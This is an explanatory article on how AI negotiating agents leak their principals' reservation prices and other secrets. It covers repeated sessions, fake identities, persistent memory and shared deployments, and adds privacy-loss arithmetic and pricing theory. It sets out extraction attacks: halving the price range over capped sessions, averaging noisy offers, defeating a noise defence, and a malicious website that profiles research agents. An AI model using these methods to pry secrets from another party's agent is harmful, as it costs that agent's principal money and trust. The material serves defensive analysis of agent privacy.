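# How AI negotiating agents leak secrets across sessions, counterparty identities and shared memory

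## What can leak from a negotiating agent, and where does it accumulate?

An AI negotiating agent is a program, now built on a large language model, that bargains over prices or contract terms for a person or organisation, called the principal. The agent is the delegate, and the other party, human or AI, is the counterparty.

Such agents already trade for real people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the AI company's employees bought and sold their belongings through agents built on its Claude models. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and the answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them, and the employees then handed over the goods. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project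 Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to barter for books. Large firms also use automated bargaining. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers.

### The secrets

A negotiating agent needs facts that would hurt its principal if they leaked. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The agent needs the $1,000 limit to decide when to accept, counter or walk away, but a seller who learned it would know how far to push the price. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues, for corporate purchasing, that because the agent has a legitimate use for such a figure, the control has to act on what the agent sends out rather than block access to it.

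A negotiating agent can leak its principal's reservation price, the worst price the principal would accept (a maximum for a buyer, a minimum for a seller). Suppose a café would pay up to $6,000 for a second-hand espresso machine, and the seller would accept as little as $4,000. The seller can tell from the market only that the café's maximum is between $2,000 and $8,000. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) draws private limits from this same range in its simulated negotiations. Any price from $4,000 to $6,000 suits both sides, and an even split gives $5,000. A seller who learns the café's maximum can ask for just under $6,000 and wait, which costs the café nearly $1,000 more than the even split.

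Secrets other than prices also affect the price. The café may have a deadline because it opens on Monday. It may have no outside offer, or a very good one. It might care far more about delivery than about the warranty. Even the existence of a limit can be sensitive. In a test item from Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), someone selling a used car asks $15,000 but would take $12,000. The seller forbids the agent to reveal the minimum, admit that one exists, or show that the seller is motivated. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest acceptable price.

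Withholding everything would be a poor policy, because agents need to disclose some information to find good deals. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents swap goods, telling each agent either how the other ranked the goods or the exact values the other placed on them. When given exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol agents' combined gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents' rose from 72% to 86%. The experimenters disclosed this information themselves, so the result concerns how agents use information, not how they leak it.

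Researchers disagree about how much a principal loses when its maximum leaks. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a negotiation benchmark built around a scripted counterparty that, once it hears the principal's limit, offers exactly that limit and nothing better. A careful rule-based delegate captured 0.70 of the available surplus, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. The same delegate captured 0.00 when one sentence stating the limit was added.

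Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found nearly the opposite when language models played both sides. They told only one agent the other's reservation price, then had the two haggle over cheap groceries and household goods. Across five models, the uninformed agent got 58% to 70% of the surplus. The informed agent seems to have drifted towards its uninformed opponent's ambitious opening price.

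Liu accepts this evidence and describes the scripted counterparty as deliberately harsher than current models, so 0.00 is a worst case. It is still the more relevant case here, because a seller who takes the trouble to return several times, or to invent extra buyers or dealers, presumably means to use what they learn. A human can also read the delegate's replies and do the arithmetic.

### Measuring a partial leak

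An agent can reveal its limit without stating it. Rani describes an agent with a $3,000 budget for health insurance that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The offers rise by $250, then by $100. If the insurer assumes that each further increase will be 40% of the one before, the remaining increases add up to about $67, which puts the budget at about $3,017. Encrypting the budget doesn't prevent this, because the insurer can estimate it from the offers alone.

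To compare leaks of this kind we need a measure that works when nobody has said a number out loud. The usual one comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that studies how much an output reveals about the data behind it. *Privacy loss*, written ε (epsilon), is a bound on how far an observation can shift the odds between two possible values of a secret. For any reply the delegate might give, and for two candidate maximums *a* and *b*:

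Pr(reply, if the maximum is *a*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reply, if the maximum is *b*)

Smaller is more private, and at ε = 0 the replies reveal nothing at all.

Suppose the seller in the café example has narrowed the delegate's maximum to either $4,500 or $6,000 and thinks them equally likely. The seller asks for $5,500. A delegate with a $6,000 maximum answers "let me see what I can do" 60% of the time and refuses flatly otherwise; with a $4,500 maximum, it gives the soft answer only 20% of the time. If the seller hears the soft answer, the odds on $6,000 go from 1:1 to 3:1, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. A flat refusal would shift the odds toward $4,500 by a factor of two (80% against 40%). The bound ε is the natural logarithm of the larger factor, 3, which is about 1.1. If the delegate had kept to ε = 0.1, no reply could have moved the seller from 50% to more than about 52.5%. The factors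 from separate replies multiply, so the privacy losses, which are their logarithms, add up within a session and across sessions.

Rani applies this definition to the whole sequence of offers in a negotiation, with a small allowance, δ, for cases in which the bound fails. The guarantee covers only neighbouring values of the secret, those within some chosen distance of each other. Suppose maximums $100 apart count as neighbours and ε is 0.1. Maximums of $2,000 and $8,000 are 60 such steps apart, so (leaving δ aside) the guarantee for those two values is only ε = 6, and the odds between them may shift by a factor of about 400. A small ε can therefore hide a $100 difference in budget while still letting the seller tell a poor buyer from a rich one. Interpreting an ε quoted for a negotiating agent requires knowing which prices it applies between.

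### What one conversation leaks

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, October 2025) was an early systematic measurement of leakage, based on a benchmark of 200 multi-party negotiations. In each negotiation, three to seven agents held private facts relevant to the task and had up to ten rounds to agree on a joint proposal. None of the agents was an attacker. A judge model then read the transcript and graded each private fact as hidden, partly leaked (hinted at) or fully leaked (disclosed verbatim).

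With explicit instructions about what to keep secret, GPT-5 agents fully leaked 5.0% of the private facts and partly leaked another 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents fully leaked 10.2% and partly leaked 40.5%. Both models are old now, and the agents shared a goal, unlike a buyer and a seller, so these rates are a poor guide to price negotiations today. The more relevant finding is that partial leaks were about four times as common as full ones, because partial leaks make aggregation possible. Aggregation means combining partial disclosures, each harmless alone, into knowledge of a secret.

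Newer models do better but still leak. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored single replies in bargaining, in complaints and in dealings with gatekeepers. A second model, with no access to the principal's file, reconstructed what private facts it could from the conversation, and a judge scored the reconstruction, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 19.3%. Training against such an opponent cut leakage from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B from 37.0% to 5.6% and made it slightly better at the task. This is good evidence that some leakage is unnecessary and that training can remove it.

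The measured amount of leakage also depends on how many times the opponent tries to reconstruct the private facts. When Huang and colleagues pooled four differently randomised attempts by the same opponent model, they recovered 26% to 39% more private facts than any single attempt did.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in whole negotiations over refunds, bills, rents and second-hand goods. Agents were instructed never to accept terms worse than their principal's limit. Depending on the model, they told the counterparty that limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. With 16 of the 17 models, agents stated the limit more often than they broke it. One agent, offered a $140 credit on an internet bill, asked for $165 but revealed its $145 limit in the same sentence by threatening a formal complaint if the settlement was any lower, and it got $145. The scenarios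 are synthetic and the test left out the strongest commercial models, so the 80% should not be read as typical of what a firm would deploy.

Agents volunteer much of what they leak. In Liu's experiment, they stated their limit only about one percentage point more often to counterparties that fished for private information, sometimes by asking for the limit outright, than to friendly ones. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in the failures that remained after training, where the agent would make a legitimate request and then add a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A filter that checks only for suspicious questions would miss much of this leakage.

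### Where the fragments collect

In all these benchmarks, the counterparty starts with no prior information. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call such a counterparty a blind opponent, meaning that it knows only what it learns in the conversation. The benchmarks also measure a single session, which is one bounded conversation after which the delegate loses its working context. Real counterparties may start with more information, which they can get in four ways.

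The simplest method is to return in a new session. The espresso seller asks about $5,500 on Tuesday, ends the chat, and comes back on Thursday with an innocent-looking question about delivery dates that gets the delegate to reveal the Monday opening. The delegate starts Thursday's session with a blank context, but the seller still has Tuesday's notes.

The seller can also pose as several unrelated dealers, each asking one harmless question. Security researchers call these Sybil identities, which are names, accounts or keys that seem to belong to different parties but are secretly controlled by one. Refusing to deal with the first seller again doesn't help the café unless it can link the identities, or establish that they belong to the same party.

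In both cases the fragments accumulate in the attacker's notes, which the café cannot inspect or delete. The café can only limit what it discloses or find out whom it is talking to.

A third way secrets can leak is through the delegate's persistent memory, the records it keeps after a session ends and can read in later ones. After talking to one dealer, the delegate might save a note that it offered $5,200 and that the owner will go to $6,000. The note combines the fragments in one place, so a new counterparty who gets the delegate to draw on it may need only one session. Principals have good reasons to want such memory. In Anthropic's book market, the trading went well, and results fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

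The last route is shared deployment, in which one agent service acts for several principals using a common model, code or storage. The service that bargains for the café may also bargain for its competitor or for the seller. The fragments collect in the operator's systems, and they may come from principals who have never dealt with one another. *Project Deal* was a small example. In the run that decided who got what, Claude Opus 4.5 represented all 69 people, both buyers and sellers. That market was designed to be friendly, but Anthropic warns that in a less friendly one, people may try to make agents reveal information they shouldn't.

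Where the fragments accumulate determines which defences can work. If the café wipes its delegate's memory after every session, the seller still has its notes, and the delegate loses its record of who has called before. An identity check may reveal that three apparent dealers are the same one, but it doesn't stop the delegate from sending a genuine dealer a sentence from the wrong file.

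## How much can one counterparty learn by coming back?

The espresso seller's notes from Tuesday are useful only while the secret stays the same. The café's $6,000 maximum probably won't change by Thursday, so the seller can combine answers from both days. But a rival dealer's offer might expire overnight, and then Tuesday's answers about it would mislead the seller.

How the seller should combine the answers depends on whether the delegate's replies are reliable or noisy.

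### Narrowing the range

At first, the seller knows only that the maximum lies between $2,000 and $8,000. Suppose the delegate's replies to test prices always show honestly whether a price is above or below the maximum. The seller then does best by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, because either answer halves it. After *k* answers, the range is $6,000 / 2^k, which is about $94 after six answers.

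The café's owner might try to prevent this by letting the delegate answer only two such questions per session. The seller then needs three sessions:

| Session | Prices the seller asks about | Replies | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | $5,000, then $6,500 | possible, too high | $5,000 to $6,500 |
| Thursday | $5,750, then $6,125 | possible, too high | $5,750 to $6,125 |
| Saturday | $5,938, then $6,031 | possible, too high | $5,938 to $6,031 |

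The seller can now ask for $5,938 and hold out, knowing the café can pay it. An even split would have been $5,000. The cap only delayed the seller by four days. Two more sessions would narrow the range to about $6.

Real delegates are vaguer than this. A delegate can also refuse a price it could afford, at some risk of losing the machine, which makes its refusals less informative. So six answers is the seller's best case.

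An experiment on web browsing, rather than negotiation, suggests that the same kind of search works against language-model agents. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built SNOOP, a system that runs a malicious website. The site offers a visiting research agent a choice of reference links, and the agent's choice hints at what its user wants to know. The site stores the hint and offers more specific links on the next visit, even if the agent has been elsewhere in between. In a controlled test with four levels of detail, this step-by-step questioning identified the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single question that covered everything at once. This comparison shows the value of narrowing in steps, but none of the main tests isolates the effect of storing hints from earlier visits.

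### Averaging out noise

The owner could instead tell the delegate to add random noise to its offers. Suppose its opening offers average $1,000 below its maximum, with a standard deviation of $300, and the seller has worked this out. The seller can then estimate the maximum from one opening offer, and will typically be off by about $300.

If the delegate draws fresh noise in every session, averaging the opening offers partly cancels it. The average of *n* opening offers has a standard deviation of $300 / √n, which is $100 after nine sessions and $50 after 36.

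Noise therefore helps the café a good deal, because the seller needs four times as many sessions to halve the error. With honest replies, one more answer would halve it. A seller with only a few days won't come back 36 times, but a supplier that bargains with the same firm every week might.

Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If the delegate opens $700 below its maximum but the seller believes the gap is $1,000, the seller's estimate of that maximum stays $300 too high however many sessions the seller holds. Noise that the delegate draws once and reuses in every session doesn't average out either.

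### Adding up the privacy loss

Halving and averaging are two specific attacks, and a seller might find a better one. Privacy loss, ε, covers every attack because it bounds how much any observation can reveal. The rules for combining the losses from several sessions are called composition rules.

Under the basic rule, if each of *k* sessions has a loss of at most ε and an allowance of at most δ, the total loss is at most kε and the total allowance is at most kδ.

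Adding up the maximum leak from each session gives the worst case, in which the delegate gives its most revealing answer every time. For the delegate described earlier, a soft answer triples the odds on a $6,000 maximum and a flat refusal halves them, so ten soft answers in a row would multiply the odds by about 59,000. But even when its maximum is $6,000, that delegate typically gives six soft answers and four refusals in ten sessions, which multiply the odds by about 46. A seller who started at 50% would still end up 98% confident that the maximum is $6,000.

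The advanced rule takes advantage of this partial cancellation. In the form that Rani gives, it is:

total ε ≤ √(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + k × ε²

The first term grows only with the square root of the number of sessions. With ε = 0.1 per session and a δ of one in 100,000, a hundred sessions give a total loss of 5.8 under the advanced rule and 10 under simple addition. For a seller who returns ten times, however, the losses simply add up, because addition gives 1.0 and the advanced rule gives 1.6. The advanced rule gives the lower total only from the 29th session. If ε is 1 or more, it never does, because the second term alone is at least as large as the simple sum.

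### A defence tested one negotiation at a time

Rani tested a noise defence on 3,000 simulated negotiations. Formulas generated all the offers without a language model, so the results cover numerical concessions but not what an agent might reveal in words.

The undefended delegate follows a fixed rule, in which T is the number of rounds and α sets how quickly the delegate gives ground:

offer in round t = opening + (maximum − opening) × (t/T)^α

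Suppose the café's delegate starts from $4,000 and concedes evenly (α = 1) over three rounds. It offers $4,667, then $5,333, then $6,000.

Rani trained three kinds of machine-learning model to guess the maximum from such a series of offers. A guess counted as correct if it was off from the true maximum by no more than 5% of the width of the range of possible maximums, which is $300 for a range of $2,000 to $8,000. The models were right 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been right about 10% of the time.

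The defence adds random noise to each offer. The noise is largest in the early rounds and shrinks towards the end, with a standard deviation of:

σ_t = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β

The delegate then lowers any offer above its maximum to that maximum, which is called clipping. With σ_max at 0.25, accuracy fell to 40.2% for the random forest, 38.5% for the boosted trees and 32.5% for the neural network. That setting is a quarter of the range if Rani's noise uses the same scale as the guesses. Rani also tried an adaptive neural network, which updated itself on the noisy offers and reached 34.1%.

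With the defence, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching a deal took about 1.4 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0% of the principal's limit to 90.8%. Rani counts the higher price as a gain, but it is a loss for a buyer whose limit is a maximum. The café would pay about $108 more.

The 34.1% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three standard attackers had trained only on offers without noise, so the noisy offers were unfamiliar to them. The adaptive attacker was meant to fix this, but it did worse than the random forest, which hadn't adapted to the noise. An attacker that accounts for the noise should do at least as well as the best one that doesn't, so a better adaptive attacker probably exists.

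#### The formal guarantee

The privacy loss can be calculated from Rani's parameters. Rani defines the loss in each round as Δ/σ_t, where Δ is the gap between the two maximums being compared. Here Δ is 1, the whole range. The tested setting has three rounds and a minimum noise of 0.05. Rani doesn't state β, so the table uses β = 1 as an illustration.

| Round | Noise (share of range) | Noise in dollars | Privacy loss |
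|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | $1,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.083 | $500 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | $300 | 20 |
| Total | | | 38 |

Other values of β give totals between 28 and 60. A loss of 38 allows the odds to shift by a factor of e^38, a 17-digit number, so the guarantee provides no meaningful protection. Ten negotiations bring the total to 380. Rani accepts that the total may be large and relies on the measured accuracy instead.

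The losses are smaller for maximums that are closer together. If two maximums are only $100 apart, every loss in the table is divided by 60. One negotiation then has a loss of about 0.63 and can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.9, which is decent protection. After ten negotiations, the loss is 6.3 and the odds can shift by a factor of up to about 560.

Even these figures make the defence look stronger than it is. Rani's shortcut leaves out a factor in the standard formula for this kind of noise, about 4.8 when δ is one in 100,000. Rani also uses the advanced composition rule to limit the growing losses of the late rounds, but every round here has a loss of at least 4, and at that level the rule gives a higher total than simply adding the losses.

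#### What a returning seller could do

Rani's attacker watches a negotiation without taking part. A real seller can reject every offer until the last round, when, under Rani's formulas, the delegate is weakest.

By the last round, the delegate's offer before noise is its maximum, $6,000. Half the time, the noise raises the offer and clipping brings it back to exactly $6,000. The other half, the offer ends up lower. A seller who guessed that the maximum equals the last-round offer would therefore be within $300 of it 84% of the time, after a single negotiation and without machine learning. Rani's attackers did much worse, presumably because many of the simulated deals closed earlier or because training on noise-free offers had made their guesses less accurate.

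A seller who comes back can do better still. Over five negotiations that reach the last round, there is an 81% chance that the delegate will offer exactly $6,000 at least twice. No other figure is likely to repeat, so the repetition gives away the maximum to the dollar. (These are calculations from Rani's formulas. Rani didn't run this attack.)

Rani recognises part of the problem. The experiments clipped the delegate's offers at the secret, but the formal proof assumes a public ceiling above it, and Rani recommends that version for real use. With a higher ceiling, though, if the offers still climb all the way to the maximum, the noise would push half of the last-round offers above what the café can pay. The delegate would be safer if it stopped conceding well short of its maximum, though it would lose some deals.

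Each attacker also saw only one negotiation per maximum. Rani warns that someone who correlates several negotiations with the same agent may infer the secret despite the noise, and leaves repeated dealings to future work. The fall from 83% to between 32% and 40% therefore applies to an observer of one negotiation, and we can infer little from it about a seller who comes back.

### Do AI agents exploit repeat dealings?

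So far we have assumed a careful seller who keeps notes and does the calculations. Many counterparties will be AI agents, though, and the best evidence on how they handle repeat dealings suggests that most make poor use of what they learn.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 language models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. The models bought their stock by haggling with suppliers in a chat. A fixed program set each supplier's prices and decided which offers to accept, and a language model only put those decisions into words. The roles are reversed from the café example. Here the supplier has a secret minimum price, and the AI buyer keeps coming back.

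One supplier quoted ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75 and a hidden floor of ¥101.27. The suppliers' floors never changed, so across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, every price a buyer had already paid was evidence about the floor.

To measure whether buyers used this information, Fan and colleagues compared each repeat purchase with the lowest price the buyer had previously paid that supplier for that item. They averaged the overpayments, counting a new low as zero. They then randomly shuffled the order of the buyer's prices 400 times and computed the same average for the shuffled orders. The score is the actual average divided by the shuffled one. A score of 1 means the buyer overpaid as much, on average, as it would have if its prices had come in random order. A score below 1 means the buyer tended to hold or improve on its best price.

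For example, a buyer might pay ¥110, then ¥120, then ¥130 for the same item over the year. The second purchase costs ¥10 more than the best earlier price and the third costs ¥20 more, for a total of ¥30. The average total across all six possible orders of these prices is ¥16.70, so the buyer's score is 30 divided by 16.70, or 1.8. A buyer who paid the same prices in the reverse order would score 0.

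Of the 18 models, only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.834) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.918) scored below 1, and the median was 1.369. Fifteen models did worse than shuffled versions of their own prices by more than two standard deviations, meaning they tended to get their cheaper deals first. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which captured the largest share of the bargaining range per deal, scored 1.421 on repeat purchases.

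The benchmark comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba, whose own model scored best. That is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but it matters less for the other models' poor results. The suppliers also drew a new opening quote for each negotiation, and the records don't include those quotes, so some of the later negotiations may have started from a worse position.

Most models also captured less of the bargaining range in the second half of the year. Fan and colleagues offer three possible causes but couldn't separate their effects. First, when the conversation grew too long, the software deleted its oldest parts, including old prices. Second, the models had a store of 20 notes that survived these deletions, but only 2.1% of their actions involved notes. Third, the models weren't trained during the year, so they could improve only by reasoning about their own records.

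Any of these could also explain the repeat purchases. Forgetting certainly played some part in the models' behaviour, since about a third of their catalogue and supplier searches repeated one from earlier in the same year. But having somewhere to write notes isn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.8 used the largest share of its actions for notes, 4.7%, and still scored 1.309.

A buyer that logged the lowest price each supplier had accepted for each item would have done better than almost all of them. A supplier never sells below its floor, and the floor never moves, so it can accept that price again. The buyer can open at or below that price each time and refuse to pay more. This carries little risk, because the supplier's program walks away only from offers below its floor. A buyer that never paid more than its lowest recorded price would score 0 by construction, though some purchases might take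 longer.

So these models' forgetfulness should be little comfort to the café. Every accepted price leaked information, but most of the buyers didn't record it in a useful way, which a spreadsheet would fix. The models also had a shop to run and no instruction to look for anyone's floor, unlike a seller who returns for that purpose.

### Knowing a secret and using it

A counterparty with good notes may still not get a better price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen's haggling agents did no better when they knew the other side's reservation price, and there is a similar gap between knowing and benefiting from other kinds of secret.

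Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A good negotiator would use such a list to give way on terms that matter little to it and ask for something valuable in return.

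The agents understood the list, since their written reasoning correctly identified the other side's priorities early on. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain probably isn't due to chance, though the seller's smaller loss could be. Informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. A buyer who had the seller's list gained only 0.016.

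The final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Making both agents write down a trade before each offer, including what they would give and what they would ask for, didn't make the deals more efficient.

These were one-off negotiations between copies of Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, and the secrets were the negotiators' priorities rather than their limits. Evidence from newer models is more worrying for anyone with a secret to keep. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over a price with a programmed counterparty whose reservation price, urgency and bargaining style were hidden. Because the researchers had written the program, they could calculate a near-ideal strategy against it and measure how far each model fell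 short.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. First, they gave each model the correct probabilities for the hidden facts, given everything the counterparty had said and offered so far. This closed only 1% of the gap to the ideal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. When they instead told the models the hidden facts outright, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed essentially the whole gap, and Claude Opus 4.6 closed about 70%. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained almost nothing from either kind of help.

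If this pattern holds for real counterparties, a rough estimate of the café's maximum helps an AI seller little, while an exact figure helps a lot. Repeated sessions can turn the estimate into an exact figure, so the later visits, which narrow the range from $1,500 to $94, could do more damage than the first. But the pattern may not be general. Zhang and colleagues summarise some further tests in which frontier agents closed only a limited part of the gap, even when they could see hidden information.

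A human seller can avoid the difficulty by having an AI agent collect the answers over three sessions. Once the range is down to $5,938 to $6,031, the seller can read the agent's notes and name the price.

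## How should an agent bargain if it will be recognised next time?

In the examples so far, the seller planned across several visits while the café's delegate treated each visit separately. A delegate that expects to meet the same seller again can also plan ahead, and economists have worked out what it should do. In most of their models, a single seller names a price, the buyer accepts or rejects it, and both sides calculate perfectly. Because this is pricing theory, it shows what a well-designed delegate might aim for, not how current delegates behave.

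The espresso machine is a one-off purchase, so take the café's coffee beans instead, which it buys from the same roaster every month.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose a month's beans are worth either $1,000 or $400 to a café, and the roaster thinks the two values are equally likely. There are two monthly deliveries and, for simplicity, the roaster has no costs. If the roaster could commit to one price for both months, it would choose $1,000. Only high-value cafés would buy, but expected revenue would total $1,000 over the two months, compared with $800 at a price of $400.

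If the roaster can't commit to the second price in advance, it will use the café's first answer to set it. A high-value café that accepts anything above $400 reveals its value and then pays $1,000 in the second month. If it refuses, it may pass for a low-value café and get the second delivery for $400, a gain of $600. Accepting the first offer therefore makes sense only if that also gains the café $600, which requires a price of $400 or less.

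The roaster's best plan against such a café is to ask for $400 first and $1,000 at the end. Both kinds of café accept the $400, so the first month has a privacy loss of zero. A short-sighted delegate, which accepts any price up to its limit, does much worse:

| Situation | First price | Second price | Roaster's average revenue | High-value café's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roaster binds itself | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
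| No binding price, café plans ahead | $400 | $1,000 | $900 | $600 |
| No binding price, café is short-sighted | $1,000 | $1,000, or $400 after a refusal | $1,200 | $0 |

Accepting a high price today leads to high prices tomorrow, so a buyer who expects this holds back early. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analysed it for long relationships, and Buehler, Epper and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships*, restate their result for two types of buyer. If the relationship is long and both sides value each period more than half as much as the one before, the seller charges the low price until close to the end.

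The half comes from comparing one gain now with many later. A high-value café that accepts a revealing price gains less than $600 once. If it refuses, it can gain $600 in almost every later month. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, those later gains are worth up to nine times $600, or $5,400.

Holding out therefore depends on patience. In the two-month example, a café that valued a gain next month at only half as much as the same gain now would accept a first price of up to $700. Holding out also depends on the roaster being unsure whether the café is high-value. If 80% of cafés were high-value, the roaster would do better to ask for $1,000 in both months, and a high-value café would gain nothing by refusing.

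A contract can also change the outcome. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) studies a seller who promises not to raise the price after a purchase but may still lower it. Suppose a café is buying 100 deliveries from a roaster, and a delivery could be worth anything from $0 to $1,000, with all values equally likely. A roaster that could fix all its prices in advance would earn $25,000 on average. With only the promise, it would earn roughly $7,000. With no promise, it would earn a small amount that doesn't grow with the number of deliveries. The promise lets a café accept a reasonable price without fearing an increase, but a café that would have held out anyway pays more under it.

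### Prices based on purchase history

*Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) examines why shops spend so much on tracking their customers if planning ahead protects buyers so well. In its basic model, the seller can commit to a pricing policy, including one that bases the second price on what the buyer did first.

Against buyers who plan ahead, such a policy never earns more than the best flat price. If the roaster wants high-value cafés to buy twice and low-value cafés to buy once, it can charge the high-value ones at most $1,400 in total, because otherwise they would copy the low-value ones. That brings in $900 on average. This is the average of the $1,000 from a flat high price and the $800 from a flat low one, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The same holds for any pair of values, as long as each buyer's value stays the same.

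Acquisti and Varian give two main reasons why tracking buyers can still be profitable, one of which is that some buyers are short-sighted. With the café's numbers, a price based on history earns the seller more than the flat price once more than three-quarters of cafés are short-sighted. This matters for AI delegates because many firms may use the same few models. If those models tend to accept any price within their limit, sellers have a reason to start keeping records.

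The other is personal service. A roaster that knows its customer can adjust the blend or deliver before opening time, and it can charge high-value cafés for this if they care more about it than low-value ones do.

Competition changes the prices again. Suppose many identical roasters have costs of $300 per delivery. Personal service from a familiar roaster is worth $100 to low-value cafés and $150 to high-value cafés, which make up half the market. In Acquisti and Varian's model, each roaster then charges new customers $250 and returning customers $350. No café switches, because the $100 it would save is no more than the value of the service it would lose. The café still pays $100 more than a new customer, but the $350 price is far below its $1,000 limit.

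### Sellers that learn by trial and error

A roaster that doesn't know how common high-value cafés are may use software that learns prices by experiment. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studied this problem for online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day. In its model, the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer picks the best response to it.

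One of their algorithms starts with the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and leaves it alone after each purchase. Suppose a roaster starts at $1,000 and cuts the price by 5% each time, and the café values each of 24 deliveries at $1,000. A short-sighted delegate accepts the first price and gains nothing all year or the next. The best response is to refuse ten times and then buy the other 14 deliveries at $599, for a total gain of about $5,600. (This assumes that a refused delivery costs the café nothing more, for instance because it can buy beans elsewhere for $1,000.)

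An impatient café gives in sooner. If each month counts for only 80% of the one before, its best response is to refuse four times and then pay $815.

Amin and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for sellers. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, any algorithm the seller uses will lose a fixed share of the possible revenue against some buyer, however long the series lasts. The seller can learn the buyer's value by charging random prices, because the buyer has no reason to lie when its answers can't affect later prices. But once the seller uses what it has learned to set prices, the buyer has a reason to mislead it.

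Learning does work if the buyer is much less patient than the seller. Another of their algorithms tries each price for a while and then charges whichever earned most. Longer trial periods discourage lying, since the buyer must turn down more good deals before the lie gets it a lower price. The café could be the impatient side because it needs beans every Monday.

### When one seller tells the next

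The café's roaster might also learn from the dealer who sold it the espresso machine. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, asked when a first seller would want to pass on what it learned about a buyer. They found that the first seller does best to reveal nothing, whatever the second seller would pay, if three conditions hold:

- The first seller has no stake in the second sale.
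- Buyers who value the first product more also value the second more.
- What the buyer gets from the first seller doesn't affect the value of the second deal.

Privacy is profitable for the dealer here because the café anticipates what will happen to its answers. If it expects the dealer to pass them on, it will reveal a high value only in return for a lower price on the machine. That discount costs the dealer more than it could earn from the information.

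The conditions can easily fail for a machine and its beans. The dealer might get a commission on the roaster's sales, or the machine might take only one kind of capsule. Then the dealer may want to disclose information even if nobody pays for it, which can help the café. If the roaster already assumes that the café will pay a high price, a dealer on commission may gain by sending a signal that persuades the roaster to charge less. A dealer that wants the roaster to sell less may do the opposite.

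Calzolari and Pavan also assume that the first seller can commit to its privacy policy, with no secret side deals. If the café cannot enforce the dealer's promise of confidentiality, its delegate should bargain as though the roaster will hear everything.

### Would a fresh identity help?

A delegate could avoid the ratchet by coming back under a new name. In *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman mention that buyers can do this by erasing cookies, using temporary email addresses, buying gift cards with cash or renting postal boxes. They model a single seller that can't commit to its future prices, and buyers who can hide a past purchase at some cost.

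Their example with evenly spread values gives the following prices, if a delivery is worth between $0 and $1,000 and both periods count equally:

| | First price | Second price | Seller's average revenue | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't hide | $300 | $600 for past buyers, $300 for others | $450 | $325 |
| Hiding is free | $500 | $500 | $500 | $250 |

Buyers as a group do worse when hiding is free. If they can't hide, they hesitate to make a first purchase, so the seller has to start with a low price to attract them. The seller doesn't need to do this when hiding is free, because all the buyers hide. Yet each buyer still has a reason to hide. If only one café could hide in the first market, it would pay $300 twice instead of $300 and then $600.

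Conitzer and colleagues found that making anonymity more expensive helps buyers up to a point and then starts to hurt them (a later version was published in 2012 as *Hide and Seek*). This means a new identity is worth most to the café while few other buyers use one. If every delegate used a new identity for each deal by default, all the buyers could end up paying more.

The model also assumes that the seller has no other way to identify a hidden customer. But a roaster can identify one if it delivers to the same address every month, or if it has so few customers that its stock records show who bought.

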